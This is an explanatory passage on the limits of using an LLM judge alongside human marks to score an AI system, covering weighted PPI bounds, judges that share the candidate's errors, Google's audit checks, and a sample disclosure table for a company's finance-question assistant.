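Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how much a judge's marks can add to a set of human marks for one candidate. Their result covers pass-or-fail marks, human-marked replies drawn at random, and correction methods that give the right score on average. No such method does better than weighted PPI, which can make an estimate from *n* human marks at most as precise as one from *n*/(1 − *ρ*²) human marks alone. Here *ρ* is the correlation between the human and judge marks, and *ρ*² is the share of the variation in the human marks that the judge's marks predict.

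They then proved that *ρ*² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the candidate is right. In that case, the judge can at most double the value of the human marks, however many replies it marks.

If a candidate gets 900 of 1,000 replies right and a judge agrees with people on 900 of the 1,000, the judge makes 100 marking mistakes, as many as the number of replies the candidate got wrong.

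| The judge's 100 mistakes | Variation predicted (*ρ*²) | Most that 100 human marks can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all 100 wrong replies | 0% | 100 marks |
| Passes 50 wrong replies and fails 50 right ones | 20% | 125 marks |
| Fails 100 right replies and passes no wrong ones | 44% | 180 marks |

A judge that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time but saves no human work. Even in the best case, another judge with the same agreement rate fails 200 replies, half of which are right, so people still have to find out how many of the failed replies are really wrong.

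If the judge made only 20 mistakes, 10 of each kind, 100 human marks could be worth about 480. The limit of two therefore doesn't apply when marking is much easier than answering, as it often is for a judge that has a correct reference or the source passage. Dorner and colleagues also show that weighted PPI can multiply the value of the human marks by at most four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the candidate.

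The limit is lower still when the judge and the candidate make the same mistakes. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the judge marks each reply by comparing it with the judge's own answer, and the candidate gets right every question the judge does, plus some others. The judge then gets wrong every question the candidate does, and because each has only one wrong answer, it passes all of those replies. In this case, combining the judge's marks with 100 human marks gives an estimate at most about as precise as 113 human marks alone.

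Without human marks, such a judge would also rank candidates backwards. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of the questions, and two candidates are right on all of those but give the same wrong answer as the judge wherever they are wrong. A candidate that is right on another 5% of the questions agrees with the judge 95% of the time. One that is right on another 10% agrees only 90% of the time, so the better candidate gets the lower score.

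In tests on the MMLU exam and MT-Bench, pass-or-fail judges less than doubled the value of the human marks, except when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of pass-or-fail marks helped a little. According to Dorner and colleagues, earlier studies of PPI rarely raised the value of human marks by more than 50%.

The company's example falls in the same range. The judge agrees with people on 85% of the replies and the assistant is right on about 72%, so the limit of two doesn't strictly apply. But *ρ*² is only 0.37, so even with unlimited judge marks, 100 human marks would give an estimate no more precise than about 159 human marks alone. For a margin of error of 3 points, the company would need about 860 human marks without the judge and at least 540 with it.

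### Auditing the judge

The same human sample can show whether the judge is good enough to use. Google published guidance on this in October 2026, which Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, summarised for the trade publication IT Brief. It recommends three checks:

1. Have the judge mark the same replies several times. Large swings suggest that its instructions are ambiguous.
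2. Compare its marks with those of human experts, using a chance-corrected measure such as kappa.
3. Use several judges, with at least two different models marking the same replies. Separate judges can also each mark one criterion, so that a polished style doesn't raise the score for accuracy.

The second check is the most important because a judge that always accepts "30 days" will pass the first, and two judges that both accept it will pass the third. Different models share too many errors for their agreement to replace the human comparison. The guidance suggests that agreement between models can reveal a decline in marking quality without immediate human review, and it may do so when one judge gets worse.

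For the human comparison, the company should calculate the two error rates as well as kappa.

### What to report

Fiedler recommends stating whether a score is corrected, how, and whether candidates shared the human marks. A report should also give the judge's error rates for each candidate and explain which sources of error its ranges account for. A range based only on the number of replies leaves out the judge's errors. In simulations by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, ranges around uncorrected scores almost never contained the true score, while ranges that allowed for the judge's errors did so about 95% of the time.

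To compare candidates, the evaluator should give them all the same questions and calculate a range for the difference between their scores. When resampling questions to find that range, the evaluator should keep all the candidates' replies to each question together.

Reports should also say what people didn't check. For example, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* discloses that no person audited any scoring decision, that some measurements include annotation by models, and that two of the three commercial judges came from the same tier.

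The company's own disclosure might look like this, continuing the example with 100 human marks:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Candidate | Assistant built on supplier A's model, with the version and date |
| Questions | 1,100 questions that employees emailed to the finance team |
| Reference answers | Supplier B's model, given passages from a fresh search of the documents |
| References checked | 100 drawn at random (9%). 4 were wrong and the company corrected them. The 95% range for the error rate is 2% to 10% |
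| Judge | Supplier C's model, with the reference in its prompt and no known training link to supplier A's model |
| Human sample | 100 replies drawn at random. Two employees marked each one from the current documents, without seeing the judge's mark, and a third settled disagreements |
| Judge's errors in the sample | Failed 4 of 72 right replies (6%) and passed 11 of 28 wrong ones (39%) |
| Uncorrected score | 80% on the other 1,000 replies |
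| Corrected score | 73%, with a 95% range of 65% to 80%, using weighted PPI |
| With supplier D's model as judge | 77% uncorrected, 74% corrected |
| With references by supplier E's model | 78% uncorrected, 72% corrected |

The last two rows need no extra human work, because the employees marked the assistant's replies, and those marks stay valid when the judge or the references change. But all three corrected scores depend on the same 100 human marks, so they would be close together even if the sample were unrepresentative. The uncorrected scores, which range from 77% to 80%, better show how much the result depends on the choice of judge and reference writer.

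The company can tell its managers that the assistant probably answers between 65% and 80% of these questions correctly. If the company requires at least 75% before release, this test can't show whether the assistant meets that requirement, and the next step is to have people mark more replies.
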